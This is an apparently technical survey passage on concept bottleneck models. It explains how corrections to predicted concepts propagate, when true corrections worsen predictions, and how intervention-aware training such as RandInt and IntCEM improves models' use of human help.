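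E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y).

The first network compares the image with the label, the second compares the image with each concept, and the third compares the whole list of concepts with the label. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. After a correction, it holds the corrected values fixed and searches again over the rest. The probability of any combination of the remaining values is proportional to e^(−E), where E is the total energy.

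In this model, concepts affect each other through the label. If a corrector enters "yellow breast", labels such as Kentucky warbler fit better, which in turn makes a yellow belly fit better.

Before any correction, ECBM predicted all 112 CUB concepts correctly for 71.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 39.6 percent for a concept embedding model. Their accuracy on individual concepts was much closer, at 97.3 and 96.5 percent. ECBM's mistakes are therefore concentrated in fewer photographs, as one would expect if the model infers a species and predicts its usual attributes.

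ECBM also had the most accurate concepts at every level of correction, but its task accuracy under correction was lower than that of the standard CBM and the concept embedding model. Xu and colleagues explain that the label depends more strictly on the concepts in those two models, so even a few correct values can raise accuracy significantly. In ECBM, the class network can still favour the wrong label directly from the image. On the fictional robots, a first correction slightly lowered ECBM's task accuracy. Propagating a correction can therefore improve the other concepts without improving the label much.

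### When the usual pattern fails

Propagating a correction can introduce an error when a bird is an exception to the usual relationship between concepts. Suppose the bird in the example above has a yellow breast and a white belly. Before the correction, the model gave a yellow belly a probability of 0.45, so it correctly predicted "not yellow". After the corrector accurately enters "yellow breast", that probability rises to 0.80 and the belly prediction becomes wrong. A standard CBM would not have changed the belly prediction.

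Propagation can overwrite a correct prediction if the model was not confident enough in it. Here the correction raises the logit for a yellow belly by 1.6, so it flips any correct "not yellow" prediction in which the model gave yellow a probability between 0.17 and 0.5. If the image had clearly shown a white belly and the model had given yellow a probability of 0.05, the correction would raise that probability only to 0.21, and the prediction would stay correct. With the 99 percent region, the range of probabilities that flip widens to between 0.11 and 0.5.

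The corrector can fix the belly prediction with a second correction, since all these methods keep the values a person has entered. But the selection policy may no longer suggest it. At 0.45, the belly was among the most uncertain concepts, and the policy would probably have suggested it soon. Now that its value has risen to 0.80, it looks more certain and moves down the list. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the corrector which predictions have just changed.

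An SCBM predicts a separate covariance matrix for each image, so it can in principle learn when a correction to one concept should change related concepts less. For an unusual bird, it could predict a weaker link between breast and belly. But to learn this, it needs training examples in which the usual pattern fails.

CUB with voted labels has no such examples. If a corrector confirms that a white-bellied black tern has a black back, and the model then wrongly changes its belly prediction from white to black, the benchmark even counts this as an improvement.

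AwA2 also describes each kind of animal with one fixed list of concepts. On both datasets, a few corrections can be enough to identify the class, which determines all the remaining concepts. The large gains that Singhi and colleagues report on these datasets may therefore be close to a best case.

Their third dataset, the CelebA faces, supports this suspicion. CelebA's labels describe individual photographs, and realignment helped the sequential CBM much less there. The table shows the area under the sequential CBM's curve of concept loss against corrections, where lower is better.

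| Dataset | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 6.71 | 3.15 |
| AwA2 | 4.26 | 1.13 |
| CelebA | 1.59 | 1.52 |

Singhi and colleagues attribute the result to having only eight concepts and to noise in the concept labels, which is another possible explanation. A jointly trained CBM did improve its concepts on CelebA, from 3.06 to 1.76, but its task accuracy hardly changed.

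There is a little direct evidence that propagation can make concept predictions worse. On AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that the first corrections slightly lowered the average concept AUC of both the SCBM and their own model, and further corrections raised it again. Propagation may not be the cause. Their model uses a percentile rule, so when a concept applies to fewer than 5 percent of the images, an image corrected to "present" can rank below some images where the concept is absent, which lowers the AUC even without propagation.

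A fairer test would use concept labels that describe each image, include a known share of unusual cases, and count how many correct predictions the update overwrites.

### Observing a symptom and causing one

The methods so far learn which concepts tend to occur together, but not why. Other models arrange the concepts in a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Dominici and colleagues proposed one such design, causal concept graph models. According to Marcou and colleagues, corrections in these models propagate through the graph.

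The difference matters when someone corrects an effect. Suppose a torn cartilage makes a knee swell. A model gives the tear a probability of 0.3 from the image. Swelling has a probability of 0.9 if the cartilage is torn and 0.2 if it is not.

| What happens | Probability of a tear | Probability of swelling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A doctor observes swelling | 0.66 | 1 |
| Someone makes the knee swell | 0.30 | 1 |
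| A doctor observes a tear | 1 | 0.90 |
| Someone tears the cartilage | 1 | 0.90 |

Observed swelling is evidence of a cartilage tear, so statistical propagation raises the probability of a tear. In a causal intervention, someone sets the swelling from outside, so the probability of a tear does not change. Both methods give the same result when the correction is to the tear itself, because the tear has no cause inside the model.

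A person who corrects a concept is reporting an observation, so statistical propagation seems to be the right way to update the other concepts. Updating only the corrected concept's effects would discard useful evidence about its causes. For "what if" questions, however, updating only the effects seems right. Havasi and colleagues state that their autoregressive model can revise a mistaken prediction but cannot predict what would follow if a concept were different, because it does not capture causes.

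*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) nevertheless treats inserting true values as a special case of a causal intervention. Its experiments correct random concepts level by level, starting at the top of the graph, and then measure accuracy on the concepts and the label further down. The causal model gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the alternatives. This order suits the method because a correction near the top can affect many later concepts, and few uncorrected causes are left to update. The experiments do not show what happens when a person starts by correcting a symptom.

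The graph also has to be right. When no true graph was available, the researchers used one generated by their own software. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) converts the graph into a structure that computes its consequences exactly, whereas earlier models used neural networks trained to approximate them. This guarantees that the updates follow the graph, even if the graph is wrong. The paper corrects concepts in order of their depth in the graph, but says it is unclear whether this is the most efficient order for its model.

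Some relations between concepts have no exceptions, so propagating a correction along them is safer. If there is no animal in an image, for example, there is no dog either. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) places concepts in a curved space that can represent such hierarchies, so lowering the score of a general concept also lowers the scores of the specific concepts under it. In a test on wrong predictions, a simulated corrector lowered the scores of concepts that were absent from the image. The hyperbolic model switched to the correct class for 19 percent more images than a standard model with automatically generated concepts.

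The researchers also gave the standard model a ready-made hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found no measurable benefit. WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for one dataset and 618 of 1,935 for another, and none of the concepts that contributed most to the predictions had more specific concepts below them. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a hierarchy that fits the concept list would help.

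### Reusing corrections on similar inputs

If a model repeatedly mistakes the same kind of artifact for a bone spur, the radiologist has to correct it each time. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) add a memory to the CBM so that it can reuse earlier corrections, and call the result a concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M).

When someone corrects the concepts predicted for an image, CB2M stores the corrected values and the image's encoding, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept encoder. For each new image, it finds the nearest stored encoding. If the distance is below a threshold t, it applies the stored correction to the new image's concepts and recomputes the label. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged.

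A higher threshold t reuses more corrections but matches images that have less in common. The developers choose the largest t for which overall accuracy on known data does not fall. This rule allows predictions for some images to get worse, as long as gains on others make up for it.

Steinmann and colleagues tested CB2M on four tasks. For CUB, they stored corrections for the test photographs and applied them to copies altered with noise, blur or colour changes. In the other three tasks, the model classifies a digit as odd or even, using one concept for each of the ten digits. In one, the training data contained very few nines. In another, colour was a misleading cue during training. In the third, a model trained on handwritten digits had to classify the photographed house numbers in SVHN.

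The table gives task accuracy in percent. "Matched" images are those to which CB2M applied a stored correction, and "fine-tuned" is a CBM trained further on the data the corrections came from.

| Task | All images: CBM | CB2M | Fine-tuned | Matched images: CBM | CB2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CUB | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
| Few nines | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5 | 93.7 |
| Misleading colour | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 | 85.9 |
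| House numbers | 51.0 | 57.3 | – | 39.9 | 60.8 |

Reusing corrections helped on all four tasks. The CUB result is the least surprising, because the matching image is usually another copy of the same photograph. On ordinary handwritten digits, the CBM was already right 97.7 percent of the time, and its few mistakes had so little in common that CB2M found no matches.

Fine-tuning worked better on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it. But it takes longer, and a developer cannot easily undo one bad correction. With CB2M, a user can look through the stored corrections and delete one.

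The memory can also flag images for a person to check. If a new image lies close to several earlier mistakes, the model has probably made another. On CUB, correcting the images that CB2M flagged achieved 75.5 percent of the maximum possible gain in accuracy. Correcting the images with the least confident labels achieved 70.1 percent, and correcting randomly chosen images achieved 34.3 percent. On ordinary digits, low confidence identified mistakes much better than CB2M's memory did, again because the mistakes had little in common.

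### When the match is false

A false match copies a correction to an image that does not need it. Suppose a radiologist removes a predicted bone spur because it was an artifact, and the next patient's x-ray has a similar encoding but shows a real spur. CB2M removes the real spur from the predictions too, without anyone having looked at the second x-ray. A bad update from propagation at least happens while the person making the correction is working on that image.

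On the first three tasks, CB2M applied a stored correction to only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the images that the CBM had classified correctly. But to keep this rate of false matches low, it missed 64 to 87 percent of the CBM's mistakes.

False matches make up a larger share of the reused corrections, however, because most images need no correction. The table above shows this indirectly. Before CB2M changed anything, the CBM already had the right label for about a fifth of the matched images in both the task with few nines and the task with misleading colour, and for 39.9 percent of the matched house numbers.

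A wrong correction can also still produce the right label. If CB2M replaces a seven with a nine, the label is still "odd". After CB2M reused stored corrections on the matched house numbers, 87.3 percent of the individual concept values were right. Inserting the wrong digit makes two of the ten values wrong, so if each stored correction set all ten, more than 60 percent of these images received the wrong digit, and many of them still got the right label by luck.

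Steinmann and colleagues found that overall accuracy on the altered CUB photographs rose roughly in line with the number of stored corrections. Accuracy on the matched images fell, though, because more images have a near neighbour in a fuller memory. They suggest combining the corrections from several similar mistakes, so that a single misleading neighbour has less influence.

A mistaken correction also does more damage in a memory than in a standard CBM, since every later match repeats it. Steinmann and colleagues assume that people supply correct values, but they warn that a malicious user could add false corrections. For medical use, it might be safer to show a stored correction as a suggestion and let the doctor decide whether it applies.

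## When a true correction makes the prediction worse

A radiologist who replaces a wrong concept value with the right one expects a better grade, or at worst the same one. Sometimes the grade gets worse. Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm and define it as the change in expected task loss after a corrector sets the concepts in S to their true values:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

Here R_∅ is the model's loss before any correction. Correcting the concepts in S is harmful if η(S) is above zero. This is partial harm if S leaves out some concepts, and endpoint harm if S contains all of them.

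Because η is an average, a correction can count as harmless and still worsen the prediction for some patients. The definition also compares each state with the uncorrected model, not with the previous step. If one correction lowers the loss by 0.5 and the next raises it by 0.2, the two together count as harmless because the loss is still 0.3 lower than without any correction.

Correcting some concepts can lower a model's accuracy even when correcting all of them does not. When Skirzyński and colleagues tested ECBM on their fictional robots with a rare class, accuracy fell from 86.9 to 83.4 percent with at most one true correction per robot, then rose to 93.7 percent with all the true corrections. The first correction makes ECBM stop predicting from the image while most of the concepts are still uncorrected.

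Harm from correcting only some of the concepts is the more practical worry, since few people correct everything. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts, with a training term that rewards good predictions when every concept is correct. Correcting all the concepts then lowered the loss slightly, but in 91.2 percent of the random correction orders, the corrections made the prediction worse at some point before they were complete.

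That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is because it counts any rise in loss above 10⁻⁸ nats, as *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains. The largest rise along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054, less than one percent of the uncorrected loss of 0.74 that Lai and colleagues measured on similar models.

### Two errors that cancel

Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse even if the label predictor is perfect. An invented model has the score 3c₁ − 3c₂ + 0.5 and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Both concepts are present, but the model misses both. The true label is positive.

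| Corrected | Values f receives | Score | P(positive) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| c₁ only | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| c₂ only | (0, 1) | −2.5 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The model first predicts the right label because its two errors cancel. Correcting c₂ alone removes one error and leaves the other, so the label becomes wrong. Correcting c₁ as well makes the label right again.

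Whether correcting c₂ does harm on average depends on how often the two errors occur together. Suppose the label is positive whenever the true values give a score above zero. Among images where the model predicts (0, 0) but c₂ is present, correcting c₂ alone turns a right label into a wrong one if c₁ is present too. If c₁ is absent, the true score is −2.5, and the same correction turns a wrong label into a right one. Correcting c₂ therefore lowers accuracy on these images if the model has missed c₁ in more than half of them. This could easily happen if one cause, such as a dark photograph, hides both concepts.

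A developer can look for such pairs in held-out data with annotated concepts by counting how often errors coincide, and by correcting each concept alone and then each pair together. For the 112 bird attributes, these corrections take 6,328 runs of the label predictor per image, or about 0.2 seconds at the speed Shin and colleagues measured.

### A label predictor trained on predicted values

After sequential or joint training, true concept values are unfamiliar inputs for the label predictor. *TRACE* describes this as a known failure of CBMs, in which the label predictor adapts to the concept encoder's systematic errors.

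Suppose the encoder never gives a bone spur more than 0.3, even when the spur is obvious. A linear label predictor trained on these outputs would need to give the spur more than three times the weight it would if trained on true values. When a radiologist enters 1, the spur adds over three times as much to the score as it ever did in training, which may be enough to outweigh a healthy joint space.

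Koh and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained a joint knee model with a concept weight of λ = 0.01 instead of 1, so training emphasized the grade far more than the concepts. The model's concept values matched the true ones less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

A small λ isn't a reliable warning sign, though, because its meaning depends on the scale of the two losses. The joint bird model also used λ = 0.01, yet it predicted concepts accurately. Corrections didn't improve that model either, but they helped the version that used probabilities instead of logits. The arbitrary percentiles were therefore probably part of the problem.

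Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts on SkinCon's skin images raised the average error for models trained sequentially or with either kind of joint training, whichever selection policy they used. They suspect the dataset has too few concepts, so setting them to zero or one removes information the model needs.

This explanation seems likely because, after full correction, a model without a residual channel can be no more accurate than the true concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as the amount by which the uncorrected model exceeds that limit, so full correction must lower accuracy by at least that amount. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and the true concepts allow only 70 percent, correcting every concept lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points, however well the label predictor handles true values.

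Other incomplete concept lists show the same pattern. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed concepts from CUB and the animal dataset AwA2, and several ordinary CBMs became less accurate as more of their concepts were corrected.

Before deployment, a developer can train a simple classifier on the true concept values to estimate the highest accuracy that full correction could reach. If the uncorrected CBM already exceeds that estimate, full correction will probably make its predictions worse. If the CBM is below the estimate and corrections still lower its accuracy, the label predictor is the more likely cause, and retraining only the label predictor on true concept values would test this.

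### Hidden features recorded as absent

Sometimes the corrector answers honestly, but the software records the answer wrongly. When a bird's wing is hidden, the rule that sets the attributes of hidden parts to zero gives the model "no black wing", even though the wing may well be black.

Shin and colleagues tested this rule on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the error rose as they corrected more concepts, eventually to more than seven times its original level. They traced the increase to the zeros for hidden parts. A black tern with a hidden wing, for example, loses one of the features that identify it.

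This isn't strictly intervention harm, because the inserted value is not true. But the person who answered "I can't see a black wing" made no mistake, and the prediction still got worse.

The same confusion between "unknown" and "absent" exists outside bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the chest x-ray dataset CheXpert marks some findings "not mentioned", which is not evidence that a patient lacks them.

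Shi and colleagues encountered this problem with their vision-language model because they had trained it to treat as absent every phrase that their object detector did not look for. They then trained a second version that ignored these unchecked phrases. Deleting the phrases at test time had helped the original model, but it lowered the second version's accuracy from 81.4 to 80.9 percent. An edit can therefore appear helpful because it wrongly marks phrases as absent, just as the training labels did.

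The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer, "cannot tell", which leaves the model's prediction unchanged. A developer can also repeat Shin and colleagues' test by running the whole correction procedure, including the rule for hidden features, on held-out cases whose predicted concepts are already correct. If many labels change, the procedure is at fault.

### Correcting one of several related concepts

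Correcting one concept can produce a combination of values that is absent from the label predictor's training data. Suppose "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" always have the same value in that data. A linear label predictor can then fit the data equally well with weights of 5 and −3 or with weights of 1 and 1, since both pairs add 2 when the concepts are present and 0 when they are absent.

Now the model misses both, and a corrector enters only the yellow belly. The score for the right species rises by 1 with equal weights, but falls by 3 with weights of 5 and −3. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these two sets of weights, although a penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, would favour the equal ones.

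Verghese and colleagues argue that such combinations can cause harm even if the concept list is complete. They expect the same problem when corrected concepts are combined with an unchanged residual channel. This is plausible, but they did not test it in isolation. Their bird models showed more harm when the concept list left out more information about the species, which fits the argument about the channel but has other possible explanations.

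This kind of harm could easily go unnoticed in published results on birds, because Koh and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Concept Embedding Models*) both correct mutually exclusive attributes together.

Some evidence suggests that correcting related concepts together works better than correcting them independently. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Corrections that took account of correlations between concepts fixed considerably more wrong diagnoses than independent corrections. This shows only that correcting a single concept achieves less, not that it does harm.

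Correlation between concepts is not always a problem. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers varied how often the colour of a handwritten digit matched its number. The more often they matched, the more accurate the models were after correction. A model that has learned the relation can apparently use one concept to compensate for errors in the other.

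To check for this problem, a developer can list the concepts that nearly always agree in the training data and see whether any pair has weights of opposite sign. For a label predictor with several layers, it is easier to correct one concept of each pair on held-out data and measure the loss. If the loss rises, the interface could prompt the user for both concepts together, or the model could propagate the correction to the other concept.

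### Concepts labelled by a machine

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so developers often let other models choose or label them. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three such concept lists on the robot benchmark. The first used the concepts annotators would list, but with labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The second used concepts written by a language model, and the third used single words ranked by CLIP. The table gives the CBM's accuracy in percent when every correction is true.

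| Concept list | No corrections | At most 1 | At most 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Single words | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

Averaged over the three amounts of correction, the losses were 14.7, 7.7 and 4.8 points. The two types of robot are about equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the CBM with CLIP's labels ended up barely better than that.

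To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. They entered "present" if the model gave a concept a probability above 0.5 and "absent" otherwise. They did this for the same robots and concepts as before.

An ordinary correction replaces a graded score with a standard value, and it may also change the answer, for example from absent to present. Feeding a model its own answers replaces the scores without changing any answers, so any change in accuracy must come from the replacement. The difference in accuracy between this test and one with true values shows what the true answers contributed.

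The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections. The first two lists are the hand-made ones described earlier.

| Concept list | CBM: own answers | CBM: true values | CEM: own answers | CEM: true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
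| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Single words | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

With automatic concepts, intervening with the CBM's own answers lowered its accuracy about as much as intervening with the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage, which any correction removes.

The test supports this conclusion but doesn't quite prove it. For automatic concepts, it used a type of CBM whose scores had to be overwritten with the 5th or 95th percentile from training, so some of the loss could come from inserting an unsuitable number rather than from erasing information. The CBM for the hand-made lists apparently passes only zeros and ones to its label predictor, so inserting its own answers could not change anything. The two halves of the CBM columns therefore differ in model design as well as in who labelled the concepts.

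The CEM columns avoid this last problem because the design stays the same. The CEM's own answers lowered its accuracy on every list, including the hand-made ones. But with the right concepts, using the true values instead of those answers raised accuracy by 34 points, easily enough to offset the loss. With automatic concepts, the gain was only one to three points. Across all robots, the CEM's accuracy hardly fell with the automatic lists, mainly because the procedure corrected only about 5 percent of the robots.

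Skirzyński and colleagues saw harm on real images too. On Derm7pt's skin images, a CBM with automatic concepts fell from 69.7 to 60.0 percent accuracy after up to two corrections per image, then recovered to 68.8 percent with every concept corrected. Comparing only the results with no corrections and with every concept corrected would miss nearly all of this harm. On the first 25 bird species in CUB, accuracy fell only from 84.8 to 83.3 percent with up to ten corrections, but dropped to 44.5 percent with every concept corrected. The bird result comes from a single training run.

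The own-answers test is a convenient check before deployment because it needs only images with known labels, not concept annotations. If accuracy drops, every correction starts from that lower accuracy. The developer then needs people to label the concepts in a sample of images to see whether the true values make up for the loss.

### A low harm score can mislead

A developer might be tempted to run all these checks and choose the model with the least harm. But a model that ignores every correction causes no harm at all. Lai and colleagues therefore split the effect of corrections in two. H is the average increase in loss, counting corrections that help as zero, and G is the average decrease, counting corrections that hurt as zero. Then

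corrected loss = uncorrected loss + H − G.

In the example with cancelling errors, if the corrector picks the first concept at random, H is 1.05 and G is 0.22. A developer could bring H close to zero by making the model respond less to both concepts, but that would also remove the benefit of correcting c₁.

Lai and colleagues found this trade-off in models that classify breast ultrasounds as benign or malignant from six findings, such as the shape and margin of a mass. They compared training on the average loss over possible corrections with training on the worst-case loss, and applied both models' responses to the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but reduced the useful gain by more. On one dataset, harm (H) fell by 0.039 nats and gain (G) by 0.073.

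The 21 comparisons share data and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. The models also predicted the findings poorly. A separate test on 146 cases found an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

A bad starting prediction can also make harm look low. If corrections take one model's loss from 1.0 to 0.9 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, only the second shows harm, yet its final loss is still much lower. Lai and colleagues saw this when they tested Verghese and colleagues' training penalty on harmful steps. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 lists of bird concepts but raised the loss for all 80, and most of that increase was present before any correction.

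Developers should therefore compare H, G and the loss before and after correction, using the same corrections for every model. When Lai and colleagues chose between ultrasound models by harm alone, corrections fixed fewer wrong predictions on all three datasets than when they chose by loss after correction. The difference was between 0.7 and 3.4 percent of all cases.

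## Training models to make use of corrections

CBMs are usually not trained to respond well to corrections. If a radiologist corrects two of the ten knee concepts, the label predictor f receives two true values and eight predicted ones. None of the three standard training schemes includes such a mixture, because each trains f on either true values alone or predictions alone. A label predictor that handles the mixture badly can therefore have the same training loss as one that handles it well.

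*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) argues that this missing incentive is why the benefit of corrections varies so much between models. It proposes intervention-aware training, which simulates corrections while the model is learning. This method needs no new annotations because the training data already contain the true concept values.

### Accuracy with and without help

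The standard training schemes already differ in how well their models use corrections. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiments, the independent model did best after full correction but slightly worse than the others without any.

This trade-off is much larger in the bird experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The table shows percent accuracy on CUB, averaged over five training runs, as an oracle corrects the 28 attribute groups in random order.

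| Model | No groups | 7 | 14 | 21 | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 60.3 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Sequential CBM | 53.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| Joint CBM, passing logits | 78.2 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 95.0 |
| Joint CBM, passing probabilities | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 96.4 |

The independent CBM starts 18 points behind the joint CBM that passes logits, has almost caught up after seven concept groups are corrected, and is six points ahead after fourteen. Joint training is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects only a few corrections per image. However, the size of the gap depends on the implementation, and in Koh and colleagues' version of the experiment it was only about four points before correction.

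*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the independent model's low accuracy before correction to the mismatch between its training and test inputs, but the bird results don't quite fit this explanation. Sequential training should avoid the mismatch, yet the sequential CBM was no more accurate than the independent one before correction in either experiment. Perhaps g is more accurate on the photographs it trained on than on new ones, so sequential training also gives f better predictions than it receives at test time. Joint training probably does better because g can adjust its concept scores to help predict the species.

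Those adjusted scores can cause corrections to lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. On a version of CUB with 22 attributes, the joint CBM that passes logits fell from 68.4 to 56.3 percent accuracy as the oracle corrected half of the groups, and recovered only to 65.3 percent with all of them corrected. The independent CBM rose from 44.8 to 69.5 percent. The joint model's accuracy varied by about seven points between training runs, so the size of its fall is uncertain.

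Shin and colleagues also found that, on CUB, corrections generally helped independent models most. On SkinCon's skin images, corrections raised the error under the other training schemes. The researchers tried four weights for the concept loss in joint training on SkinCon, from 0.01 to 5. Corrections didn't lower the error with any of them, so a developer can't rely on a heavier concept loss to fix the problem.

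### Two vectors for each concept

In a concept embedding model (CEM), a correction changes p, the predicted probability that weights the two vectors in each concept's mixture:

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

Correcting the concept to "present" adds (1 − p)(c⁺ − c⁻) to this mixture, and correcting it to "absent" subtracts p(c⁺ − c⁻). The shift is therefore larger when the model was more wrong, and its direction depends on the image.

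In an invented example with two numbers per vector, c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.1, so the mixture is (0.2, −0.8). If the label predictor weights the two numbers by 1 and 0.5, the concept contributes −0.2 to the score. After a corrector sets p to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 1) and the contribution rises to 2.5. In the bird models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each vector has 16 numbers, so the 112 concepts give the label predictor 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

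Ordinary training has little effect on the vectors that users later insert as corrections, because the task loss adjusts each vector in proportion to its weight in the mixture. If a concept is present in an image but the model gives it a probability of 0.1, a user would correct the error by inserting c⁺. During training, though, c⁺ has a weight of only 0.1 for such an image, so the task loss hardly adjusts it.

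### Random corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this with RandInt, short for random intervention. During training, it independently sets each concept's p to the true value with probability p_int. They use p_int = 0.25. In the example, c⁺ has its full weight in a quarter of the training passes, which raises its average weight from 0.1 to 0.325. In those passes, the task loss trains only the vector that matches the truth, while the concept loss still trains both.

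With 112 concepts, RandInt corrects 28 on average and almost never fewer than 14. A CEM trained on birds therefore learns to predict species almost entirely with corrections, and sees practically no training examples with only one or two. Even so, raising p_int lowered its accuracy without corrections only slightly, while the benefit of corrections grew until p_int reached around 0.25 and then levelled off.

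CEMs trained without RandInt gained significantly less from corrections. Once the oracle had corrected most concepts on the CelebA faces, where the concept list is incomplete, the CEM with RandInt also outperformed CBMs that use one number per concept. RandInt adds almost no training time because it only replaces some probabilities.

RandInt works less well in ordinary CBMs, where it brought small improvements on CUB but made corrections less useful on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that replacing a concept's single number discards any other information it carried, so f may learn to rely less on that concept. In a CEM, the inserted vector still depends on the image, and the task loss can keep improving it. When the list of concepts is complete, they expect an ordinary CBM with p_int near 1 to behave like an independent one, because f then trains almost only on true concept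 values.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) applies RandInt to CEMs whose concepts have sub-concepts. In these models, correcting a sub-concept to "present" also sets the broader concept to "present".

### Training on sequences of corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make two objections to RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally however much help the model has received, and it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected. Their own design, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), adds a small network that learns which concept to ask about next. This selection policy trains together with the rest of the model. Each training step works as follows:

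1. The procedure corrects each group of concepts with probability 0.25. This gives the starting state.
2. It draws a number T of further corrections, from one up to a maximum that grows from two to six early in training.
3. The policy receives the current concept vectors and a record of what has already been corrected, and outputs a probability for each possible question. The procedure samples one question, enters the true answer, and repeats this step until it has made T corrections.
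4. It computes the loss from the label predictions at the start and end of the sequence, the policy's choices and the original concept predictions, and adjusts the whole model.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + λ_roll · L_roll + λ_concept · L_concept.

L_concept is the usual penalty for wrong concept predictions. L_pred penalises wrong labels both before and after the T corrections:

L_pred = (CE_start + γ^T · CE_end) / (1 + γ^T).

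CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. With γ above 1, a wrong answer is penalized more after corrections than before them, and the difference grows with the number of corrections. The difference is mild at the standard setting of 1.1, where the final prediction gets 52 percent of the weight after one further correction and 64 percent after six. On CUB, varying γ from 0.5 to 2 changed the results little, even though values below 1 give the final prediction less weight. The heavier penalty is therefore probably not the main source of IntCEM's gains.

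### A greedy target for the policy

L_roll trains the policy to imitate Chauhan and colleagues' "skyline", which always picks the correction that gives the true label the highest probability. It is the cross-entropy between the skyline's choice and the policy's probabilities, averaged over the T steps. The skyline needs the true label and concept values, which are available only during training. After training, the policy has to choose corrections without them.

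This target differs from rules such as ECTP and CooP, which favour questions likely to change the current prediction, even if the change is large and not towards the right label. The skyline's choices favour the right label by definition. Like those rules, the target is greedy and is based on only one correction at a time.

### Learning from discrete choices

L_pred also trains the policy, which is harder because the choice of which concept to ask about is discrete. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the policy's output changes slightly, but a discrete choice can't change slightly. IntCEM solves this in two steps.

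It first writes a correction as a formula that also works for fractions. Let μ be 1 if the corrector sets a concept and 0 if not, and let c be the true value. The weight of c⁺ in the mixture is then

μ·c + (1 − μ)·p.

The mixture changes at the rate (c − p)(c⁺ − c⁻) as μ increases. The gradient therefore tends to be larger for concepts the model gets badly wrong, and is zero for those it already predicts perfectly.

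IntCEM then samples questions with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each question's probability and converts the sums to positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives two questions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with logarithms of −0.36 and −1.20, and the noise adds 0.1 and 1.5. The sums are −0.26 and 0.30, which give weights of 0.36 and 0.64. IntCEM selects the second question, as if the weights were 0 and 1, but computes gradients using 0.36 and 0.64. These gradients are approximate, but they make it possible to train the policy on the label loss.

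The same approach worked poorly for ordinary CBMs. In CBMs that used logits, IntCEM's extra loss terms raised accuracy after many corrections on the 22-attribute bird dataset, but results varied widely between runs and were poor with few or no corrections. In CBMs that used probabilities, the terms did not improve accuracy and could lower it. Correcting a concept in a CBM overwrites a single number, which stops the task loss from training g through that concept, whereas the task loss can still train a CEM's vectors after a correction.

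### How much IntCEM gains

The next table compares IntCEM with a CEM of the same architecture trained with RandInt. It gives accuracy in percent by the share of concept groups the oracle has corrected. The oracle corrects groups in random order, except in results marked as using IntCEM's own policy to choose the questions.

| Task and model | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
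| CUB: CEM | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
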